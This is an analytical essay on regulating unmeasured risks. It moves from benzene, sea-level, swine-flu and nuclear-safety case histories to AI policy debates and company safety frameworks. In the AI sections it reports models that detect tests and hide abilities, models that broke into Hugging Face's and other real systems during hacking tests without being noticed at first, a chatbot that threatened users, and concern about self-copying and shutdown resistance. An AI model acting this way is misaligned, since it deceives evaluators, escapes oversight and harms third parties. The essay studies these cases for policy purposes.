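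On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general" AI moved from 2027 to 2028 between August 2025 and July 2026. The date moved back by about as much time as had passed, which suggests slightly slower progress than forecasters had expected, but no major change in their outlook. The forecast for the site's harder question has changed more. The date was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. In July 2026, it was October 2032. Most of the change came between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and the date has hardly changed since.

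A forecaster can coherently revise a forecast in the same direction several times, as long as they could not have predicted the next revision. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, which is consistent with honest revision. Past underestimates are a weak reason to think today's forecasts are still too late, because forecasters may already have corrected for them. Todd had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

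There is a limit to how much a coherent forecaster should expect to change her mind. If she starts with probability p and adds up the squares of all her changes until the question is settled, the expected total is p(1 − p). For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who went from 30% to 60%, down to 20%, up to 50%, and then saw the event happen would have a total of

0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.59.

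One such total could be bad luck. But a forecaster whose totals were that high across many unrelated questions would be overreacting to news, even if each change seemed sensible at the time.

Older forecasts can also look wrong only because opinion has changed. Cotra's biological anchors report put transformative AI at about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the report was right that computing power would drive progress, but that its date was about twenty years too late. Nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, so that verdict compares Cotra's forecast only with newer ones. Cotra later revised her date to 2040, but if transformative AI arrives in 2050, her original date will have been right.

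## What happened when other risks had to be measured first

Nobody can check Cotra's dates yet, but officials have had to decide about other dangers without a reliable number, and the results are known in several cases. These cases only partly support the claim that requiring measurement leads to neglect. American workers probably died because a court wanted better evidence about a chemical, but a mass vaccination in 1976 went wrong partly because nobody was required to estimate how likely an epidemic was.

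### Benzene

Benzene is an industrial solvent and an ingredient of petrol. According to Infante, in *Benzene*, doctors in Sweden and France reported in 1897 that it was damaging workers' blood and bone marrow. By the 1970s, several studies had also linked heavy exposure to leukaemia. The American limit for workplace air was then 10 parts per million (ppm). In 1977, government researchers reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio plants in the 1940s. In February 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit to 1 ppm.

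OSHA couldn't say how many lives the lower limit would save. Most of the known victims had breathed far more than 10 ppm, few employers had kept good records of exposure, and leukaemia can take more than 20 years to appear. OSHA's policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The agency called the benefits "likely to be appreciable" but said nobody could calculate them. The oil industry challenged the rule in court. Its witness had calculated that the lower limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years. OSHA rejected this estimate but offered no other, so the judges had only the industry's figure.

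The Supreme Court struck down the rule in July 1980 by five votes to four. Stevens (1980), writing for four of the five justices in the majority in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, held that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. He wrote that this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", since OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them and had no duty to calculate an exact probability. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, replied that the evidence was often too poor to show even that a significant risk was more likely than not, so workers would bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

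Better evidence came in April 1987, when *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) used old air samples to estimate how much benzene each worker in a group had breathed. The group had suffered 3.4 times the expected number of leukaemia deaths (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4). OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) restored the 1 ppm limit from that December. By then, OSHA estimated that even 1 ppm would eventually kill about 10 in every 1,000 workers, according to The Synergist (2016), a magazine for workplace health specialists. That is ten times Stevens's example of a significant risk.

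Nicholson and Landrigan estimated in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will ultimately cause 30 to 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The table compares this with the industry's figure, using OSHA's 1978 estimates of the rule's cost: $266 million for equipment, about $196 million in running costs in the first year and $34 million a year after that, or roughly $770 million over ten years.

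| Source of estimate | Deaths prevented in about ten years | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Industry witness | About 3 | $230 million |
| Nicholson and Landrigan, low | 30 | $26 million |
| Nicholson and Landrigan, high | 490 | $1.6 million |

The comparison is rough. Nicholson and Landrigan's figures include some workers who breathed more than 10 ppm, which was already illegal, and employers might not all have obeyed a stricter rule. But the estimates differ so much that a reasonable official could have opposed the rule based on one estimate and supported it based on another. OSHA made its case much weaker than it needed to be by declining to give even a wide range.

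By OSHA's figures, the decision was much easier for rubber manufacturing, which employed more than two-thirds of the 35,000 workers whose exposure would fall. Protecting them would have cost $34 million at first and less than $1 million a year afterwards. The initial cost per worker was $1,390 in rubber, compared with $82,000 in the part of the oil industry that made benzene. A rule for rubber alone would therefore have needed to prevent far fewer deaths to break even.

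The benzene case supports the premise that acting late is worse than acting early. It is weaker evidence that institutions treat unmeasured risks as zero, because OSHA did try to act without quantifying the risk. The Supreme Court's ruling left the old limit in place, but it can't fully explain why OSHA took another seven years to lower it, since the Court had asked only for a rough estimate of the risk.

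### Sea level

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, had to decide in 2007 what to do about a danger that its models couldn't represent. Ice sheets lose ice when it melts or slides into the sea, and the sliding can speed up if the floating ice in front breaks away. In 2001, the IPCC had thought it very unlikely that faster sliding would make sea level rise much faster during this century. Since then, scientists had seen ice in Greenland and Antarctica thin rapidly, and IPCC (2007) acknowledged that existing models left out some of the processes responsible.

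The IPCC's summary for governments projected that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions and on the model. These figures excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Subglacial Water System Moving Faster Than Previously Thought*, the IPCC explained that the published literature gave no basis for estimating these changes. As an illustration, it added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the loss of ice through faster flow grew in proportion to warming. Larger increases were possible, but the IPCC could give neither a probability nor an upper limit for them.

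The IPCC's highest projection of sea level rise was 88 cm in its 2001 report and 59 cm in its next one, but only the 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about the ice. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, pointed this out after some newspapers wrongly reported that the IPCC had lowered its highest projection to 59 cm, or even 43 cm. The highest published figure had fallen partly because scientists had become less sure that the ice was stable. Many scientists thought the new range understated the threat to coastal cities, according to Scienceline's *The Iceflow Cometh* (2007).

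This is the clearest example of people treating an unmeasured risk as zero, although the mistake was mostly the readers'. The IPCC stated the omission in the table itself, but a newspaper could easily print "59 cm" without the words above it. The evidence here doesn't show that any city built a lower sea wall as a result. If the IPCC had added the illustrative 20 cm to the highest figure in the table, and labelled the result as an illustration, reporters could have quoted 79 cm.

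Scientists could also use a simpler method that didn't model every process in the ice. They could measure how fast the sea had risen at different temperatures in the past and extend the relationship. Rahmstorf (2010) acknowledges the objection that this method also leaves out sudden changes in ice flow, but replies that such changes would make its projections too low. The projections would then still be useful as a minimum. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, did include an estimate for ice flow. The top of its likely range for sea-level rise was 82 cm for the last two decades of the century if emissions stayed very high.

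### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, an unfamiliar flu virus spread among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes what followed. The virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

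President Ford's advisers had not given him a probability that swine flu would cause an epidemic in 1976. The scientists thought one was possible, but officials made the warning stronger as they passed it on. By mid-March, the health secretary was telling the White House budget office that there was evidence of a major epidemic that autumn, and that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. Fermi had made a 10% chance sound negligible by calling it a "remote possibility", whereas these officials turned a possibility of unknown size into something close to a prediction.

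Vaccinations began in October. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. The government stopped the programme in December, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. The public also steadily lost confidence in the health authorities, as Neustadt and Fineberg describe.

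Neustadt and Fineberg thought the specialists were too confident in theories based on little evidence. They also criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to, and for failing to set out the uncertainties in a way that would prepare them to reconsider. The government could have decided only to make the vaccine, and waited for another outbreak before using it.

The lack of an epidemic doesn't prove that the plan was a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that an epidemic would kill 50,000 people. Vaccinating everyone in advance would save 25,000 of them, and storing the vaccine until an outbreak would save 20,000. If side effects kill 30 people, then counting only lives, vaccinating in advance is better when the chance of an epidemic is above

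30 / (25,000 − 20,000) = 0.6%.

An official who put the chance at 2% in March should have planned to vaccinate. But months then passed without another outbreak. If a coming epidemic would have had an 80% chance of showing itself somewhere by October, the official's estimate should have fallen to

(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.4%,

and the vaccine should have stayed in storage.

With other figures, vaccination would still have been the better choice in October. So requiring a probability might not have prevented the programme, but it would have given officials an estimate to update and a reason to ask what would change their minds. Congress's auditors later made a similar recommendation, that the health department should set dates for formally reviewing any programme based on very limited evidence.

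### The Rasmussen report

American nuclear regulators had the opposite problem, because they had a number and relied on it too much. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show a doubtful public that reactors were safe, but there had been too few serious accidents to calculate how often they happen. It commissioned a study, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, to estimate how often individual parts fail and combine the estimates for every chain of failures that could lead to disaster. Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the commission, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

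The difficulty is that separate parts can fail for the same reason. Suppose a pump fails once in 100 years, and its backup fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will be out of action once in 100,000 years. But if a fire that disables both breaks out once in 10,000 years, the combined rate is

1/100,000 + 1/10,000 = 11/100,000,

which is 11 times as high. An analyst who overlooks the fire can know exactly how reliable each pump is and still be badly wrong about the danger.

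The final report, in October 1975, put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 per year. According to an introduction to *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), the Union of Concerned Scientists' critique of the study, the federal government used the study as definitive proof that reactors were safe. Congress pressed for an independent review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis.

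Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's method but not the confidence in its results. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that the panel had no reason to think Rasmussen's group had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure the group had "greatly understated the uncertainty". *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which presents the view of the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the risk estimates were probably too high and, if too low, were off by a factor of 4 at most.

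The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the panel in January 1979 with its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report*. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and agreed that experts had not reviewed the work properly before publication. In a passage quoted by WISE International, a group opposed to nuclear power, it also said that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

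Ten weeks later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. If American power reactors had by then run for about 500 years in total, the study's estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one such accident, and a risk ten times as high implied a 22% chance. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely under the higher figure, which is substantial evidence, but not proof, that the original estimate was wrong. People who had accepted Lewis's wider uncertainty had less reason to be surprised.

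The accident at Three Mile Island also showed that the study was useful beyond its headline figure. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's group had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses this kind of analysis widely, alongside engineering judgment.

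### Late lessons and false alarms

Four cases can show what sometimes happens but not how often. The European Environment Agency has collected many more in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013). The second volume contains 20 case studies, including leaded petrol, tobacco and mercury in fish, according to The Nature Institute. In most of them, somebody gave an early warning, nobody acted on it, and people or wildlife were harmed.

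However, the European Environment Agency was looking for such cases, so their number doesn't show how often warnings turn out to be right. A collection of needless regulations could be just as long. The agency acknowledges that the 2001 volume's failure to examine false alarms left a gap. Some contributors also took part in the events they describe. Infante, who wrote the chapter on benzene, had helped conduct the study of the Ohio plants that prompted OSHA to act.

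Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed specialists. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, meaning that a government had regulated a danger that was minor or didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, accept only four as genuine false alarms: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a disease of maize. Most of the others were real risks, questions scientists had not settled, or alarms that never led to regulation.

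The 88 cases are a sample of critics' complaints, not of regulations, so finding four false alarms among them doesn't mean that 4.5% of precautionary rules are needless. Needless rules that nobody wrote about would not appear in the sample, however many there were. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms. And a needless ban is harder to discover than a harmful approval. Researchers can eventually count the victims of a harmful chemical that a government permitted, but few people are exposed to a harmless one after it is banned, so there is little chance of learning that the ban was unnecessary.

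The review weakens one argument against precaution. People who wanted to show that regulators overreact had good reason to choose their strongest examples, and most of those examples did not hold up when examined. But classifying them required judgment, since a government can spend far too much on a risk that is real but tiny. The European Environment Agency, which published the chapter, also has a clear view of its own. Its *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

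### How far AI is comparable

The benzene dispute resembles arguments about AI because the evidence came from conditions unlike the ones people cared about. Scientists had data on heavy exposure and wanted to know about light exposure. Suppose 10 ppm kills 100 of every 1,000 workers. Then 1 ppm kills 10 if the risk is proportional to the dose, but nobody if exposure below 2 ppm is safe. Both assumptions fit the data at 10 ppm. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay comparing AI with toxic chemicals, warns that AI developers can similarly influence a safety result by choosing the test. A good test score likewise can't show on its own how a system will behave in use.

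American agencies responded to years of quarrels over such assumptions by trying to separate the scientific assessment of a risk from the political decision about how much risk to accept, as a 1983 report from the National Academy of Sciences recommended. This carries over to AI fairly well. A company could publish what its tests found, and how uncertain those findings were, before anyone argued about whether to release the system. According to the essay on chemicals, the 1983 report didn't end the disputes, but it made it easier for people to say what they disagreed about. The essay also cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who feared that ever more refined measurement would become a permanent excuse for delay.

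A long delay would be harder to justify for AI than for benzene, since waiting is less likely to produce the missing number. Benzene was the same substance in 1987 as in 1978, and researchers could trace workers who had breathed it decades earlier. AI companies replace their systems within months, and as the essay points out, even a minor change can alter how safe a system is. Rasmussen's group had records of how often valves and pumps failed, and the flu experts had earlier pandemics to compare with. Estimates of extinction risk from AI have no such records to draw on, so Lewis's criticism applies more strongly to them.

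Many present harms from AI are more like benzene because they can be measured. Researchers can count, for example, the people whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. The essay argues that the difficulty of measuring advanced AI is no excuse for neglecting these present harms. Requiring rough numbers for them would be reasonable, provided that companies let outsiders see the data. The essay opens with DuPont, whose scientists found signs around 1961 that some of its chemicals harmed rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

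A mistaken delay could also be much harder to correct with AI. Benzene killed workers gradually, so the 1987 rule came too late for some of them but still protected the rest. At Three Mile Island, the building around the reactor contained most of the radioactive material, and regulators had time to learn from the accident. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that anyone would have the chance to learn from the first serious failure and correct the mistake.

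## How AI policy handles risks that cannot yet be measured

Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act on a danger from AI before they understand it, but they may act too late if they wait for proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that world leaders requested at a 2023 summit, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), warns that ineffective early measures can also become entrenched.

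The 2025 edition mentioned two kinds of rule that might ease the dilemma. The first requires developers to add particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and the second requires them to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The choice matters most when a test is inconclusive, because a developer could then release the model under the first kind of rule but not under the second.

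### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They wanted researchers and officials to list the ways AI could cause harm, study how much risk AI adds in each case, list the possible policies, and draw up a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

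People who take this view often stress marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what existing tools allow. If a terrorist can find the same instructions with a search engine as with a chatbot, restricting the chatbot will achieve little. Some also want governments to decide in advance which evidence would lead to which policy, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will appear can still agree on the response.

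Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring too much evidence before regulating can prevent people from getting that evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

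Some harms are also harder to study than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still describe members of that group in subtly different terms. A review cited by Casper and colleagues found that many tests meant to show whether AI is harmless mostly reflected a model's general capability. A government that relied on such tests could conclude that a model was safer just because it was more capable.

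Casper and colleagues also cite a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They think AI companies have a similar interest in delay, and they note that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 article had company ties that it did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they don't show that its argument is wrong. The history of tobacco shows that an industry can use a demand for evidence to delay regulation, but not whether a particular demand is reasonable.

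The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Casper and colleagues distinguish between rules about what developers may do and rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt rules about procedure now, since these produce the missing information.

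Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, report serious incidents, and protect employees who reveal violations. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues object that this proposal gave regulators no particular role. Bommasani and colleagues have since proposed that governments require companies to disclose more about their safety practices and shield outside researchers from legal action. Since both groups support gathering evidence, the main dispute is whether governments should impose costly restrictions before that evidence arrives.

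Casper and colleagues say that procedural rules usually impose much lighter burdens than bans. That is true of registration, but close monitoring can be a heavy burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could later be used against them in court, which discourages voluntary record-keeping. A legal duty to document risks would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

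### Safeguards tied to test results

The leading AI companies have rules that link safeguards to measured abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for a model's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, to carry out cyberattacks and to improve AI itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

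A test can leave it unclear whether a model has reached a level. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability, d the chance that the test detects the ability if it is there, and f the chance of a false alarm. If the model passes the test, the chance that it is dangerous anyway is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test wrongly flags 10% of models that lack it. If the test detects the ability 90% of the time, a model that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to 7.7% if the test detects the ability 70% of the time, and to 16% if it detects it 30% of the time. If extra safeguards are worth their cost whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, the developer should add them after a pass on either of the two weaker tests. A rule that required safeguards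 only after a failed test would not require them in either case.

Tests are becoming less reliable in this way. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model detects a test and hides an ability, d falls and a pass is less reassuring.

Companies have responded to unclear test results by adding safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against helping people make weapons, although it was not sure the model needed them. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that the model did not need them, which made the precaution fairly easy to reverse. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

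Taken literally, a rule to act whenever a danger can't be ruled out would always apply, because even the best of the three tests leaves a 2.7% chance. So companies must decide how small a chance they can ignore. OpenAI's framework leaves this to "holistic judgment". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, objects that it also sets no level of assurance for the safeguards. Relying on judgment lets OpenAI avoid defending a made-up probability, but outsiders can't check whether the company applies the same standard to every model.

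### Astra in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent.

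OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the level until 25 days later, on September 1. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an assessment led by experts, it also developed an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model on September 3, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the earlier announcement.

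This is good evidence that a company can act on a grave risk before it has proof, and without publishing a probability. However, OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under the new controls, and it decided for itself that those controls were good enough. In 2025, the company had expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on August 18 it was still promising to revise it.

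A two-week pause in training is weaker evidence for the rule, because OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July, several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI says that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High but not Critical, and a more capable unreleased model, but that Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. The company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored all the training and testing in which models could use tools.

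The attack also led others to look for similar problems. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic could have found these breaches earlier if it had looked, which supports Casper and colleagues' argument for rules that produce evidence.

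By November, OpenAI had moved closer to requiring evidence of safety. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It also describes stricter requirements for evidence during training that models behave as intended. The company says these measures slow its releases and that it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

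### Harms outside the thresholds

OpenAI's framework has something close to a written requirement that dangers be measurable. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means OpenAI can find or build a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. Dangers that don't meet all the criteria may become "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not tie to fixed thresholds. These categories include a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, and its ability to undermine the safeguards placed on it.

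Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, is another research category. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model rated High for hacking. Safety experts said OpenAI had failed to add the protections its framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

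The framework is ambiguous about whether its protections depend on autonomy. It mentions autonomy when it describes the risk, but it lists the protections without that condition. On OpenAI's reading, a lack of evidence of autonomy made the protections unnecessary. Yet the company had said in 2025 that its understanding of the dangers of autonomy was still immature, and METR's tests became unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Five months later, the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days. The attack shows the danger of making a safeguard depend on an ability that people can't yet measure well, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not one of the models involved.

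OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not fit a framework for severe harms, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It did not give difficulty of measurement as a reason.

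Researchers can measure some kinds of persuasion. For example, Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which text written by AI was as effective as text written by people. It is much harder to show how such effects would add up to a catastrophe. This difficulty may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish that it did. OpenAI still gives persuasion some attention outside the framework by prohibiting political manipulation and investigating misuse of its products. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society has to respond too, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from dealing with the risk.

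### What triggers a legal duty

A law can require companies to act without anyone first estimating how likely a catastrophe is or when AGI will arrive. The EU's AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, but it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, unless it can show that its model is an exception.

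The EU relies on a threshold measured in computing power, which is only loosely related to danger. A small model trained for hacking could be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for procedural rules, because the worst result of a badly placed one is usually unnecessary paperwork for some companies. They are more cautious about using them for bans, where a mistake would do much more harm.

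In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their 15 goals. The EU fully met nine and partly met five. The United States and Britain each fully met only one, by having a government institute for AI. AI News describes two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, as emphasising transparency and structured risk assessment. A duty to assess risks would make little sense if it applied only to risks that had already been measured.

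However, a court may require more evidence of risk than the wording of a law does. The law that OSHA used to lower the benzene limit set no numerical threshold for risk, but the Supreme Court interpreted it as requiring OSHA to show that the risk was significant. A regulator that tried to ban an AI model could face the same demand, even if it had easily obtained the company's safety documents.

OpenAI has proposed a different measurement as the basis for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In December 2026, it suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If P is the probability the model gives to a whole text of N pieces, then

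Perplexity = P^(−1/N),

so a lower figure means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies divide text differently. If two models each give a text a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, their perplexities are 10 and about 3.2, although they predict the text equally well.

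Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A limit based on perplexity alone would resemble the first step in Yankelovich's account of McNamara, measuring whatever is easiest to measure. OpenAI plans to combine perplexity with other tests and to base its first requirements on how well people can monitor a model, which reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

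### Whether a missing number caused inaction

To show that institutions neglect AI risks because nobody has measured them, it isn't enough to find that measured risks get more attention. Suppose a company adopts 90% of cheap safeguards and 10% of expensive ones, and pays no attention to whether anyone has measured the risk. If 80% of measured risks have cheap safeguards but only 20% of unmeasured ones do, the company will address

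0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of the measured risks and

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

of the unmeasured ones. The gap would come entirely from cost. Competition between companies, or disagreement about whether a danger is real, could produce a similar pattern.

Researchers could compare measured and unmeasured risks that are otherwise alike. They could also follow a single risk and see whether institutions acted after a reliable measurement appeared, while costs and competition stayed about the same. Internal records would help if they showed that officials wanted to act and held back only because they had no measurement.

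In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, members of Congress who opposed the bill complained that there was little evidence for such catastrophes, but they also worried about the bill's effect on American competitiveness.

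The following June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom had asked for advice, framed the state's choices in terms of the evidence dilemma. A few months later, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. There was still no agreed probability of a catastrophe, so the lack of one can't fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047. It may have mattered more then because SB 1047 was more demanding, or Newsom may have objected mainly to the burden on developers and cited gaps in the evidence as a respectable reason.

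Anthropic's experience is the closest thing to direct support for the neglect claim. The company had hoped that its capability thresholds would help AI developers and governments agree on when to act together, but models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic says that it added safeguards anyway, but that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. The lack of a clear measurement may therefore have made it harder to persuade others to act.

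Even this evidence is only suggestive, because competitors might have refused to cooperate with Anthropic however strong its evidence was. InfoCom reports that OpenAI regards its own pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. OpenAI proposed shared limits three months after concluding that Astra was at the Critical level, which might suggest that a clear measurement makes cooperation easier. But the proposal also came after the attack on Hugging Face, and an attack on a real company could have changed minds without any measurement.
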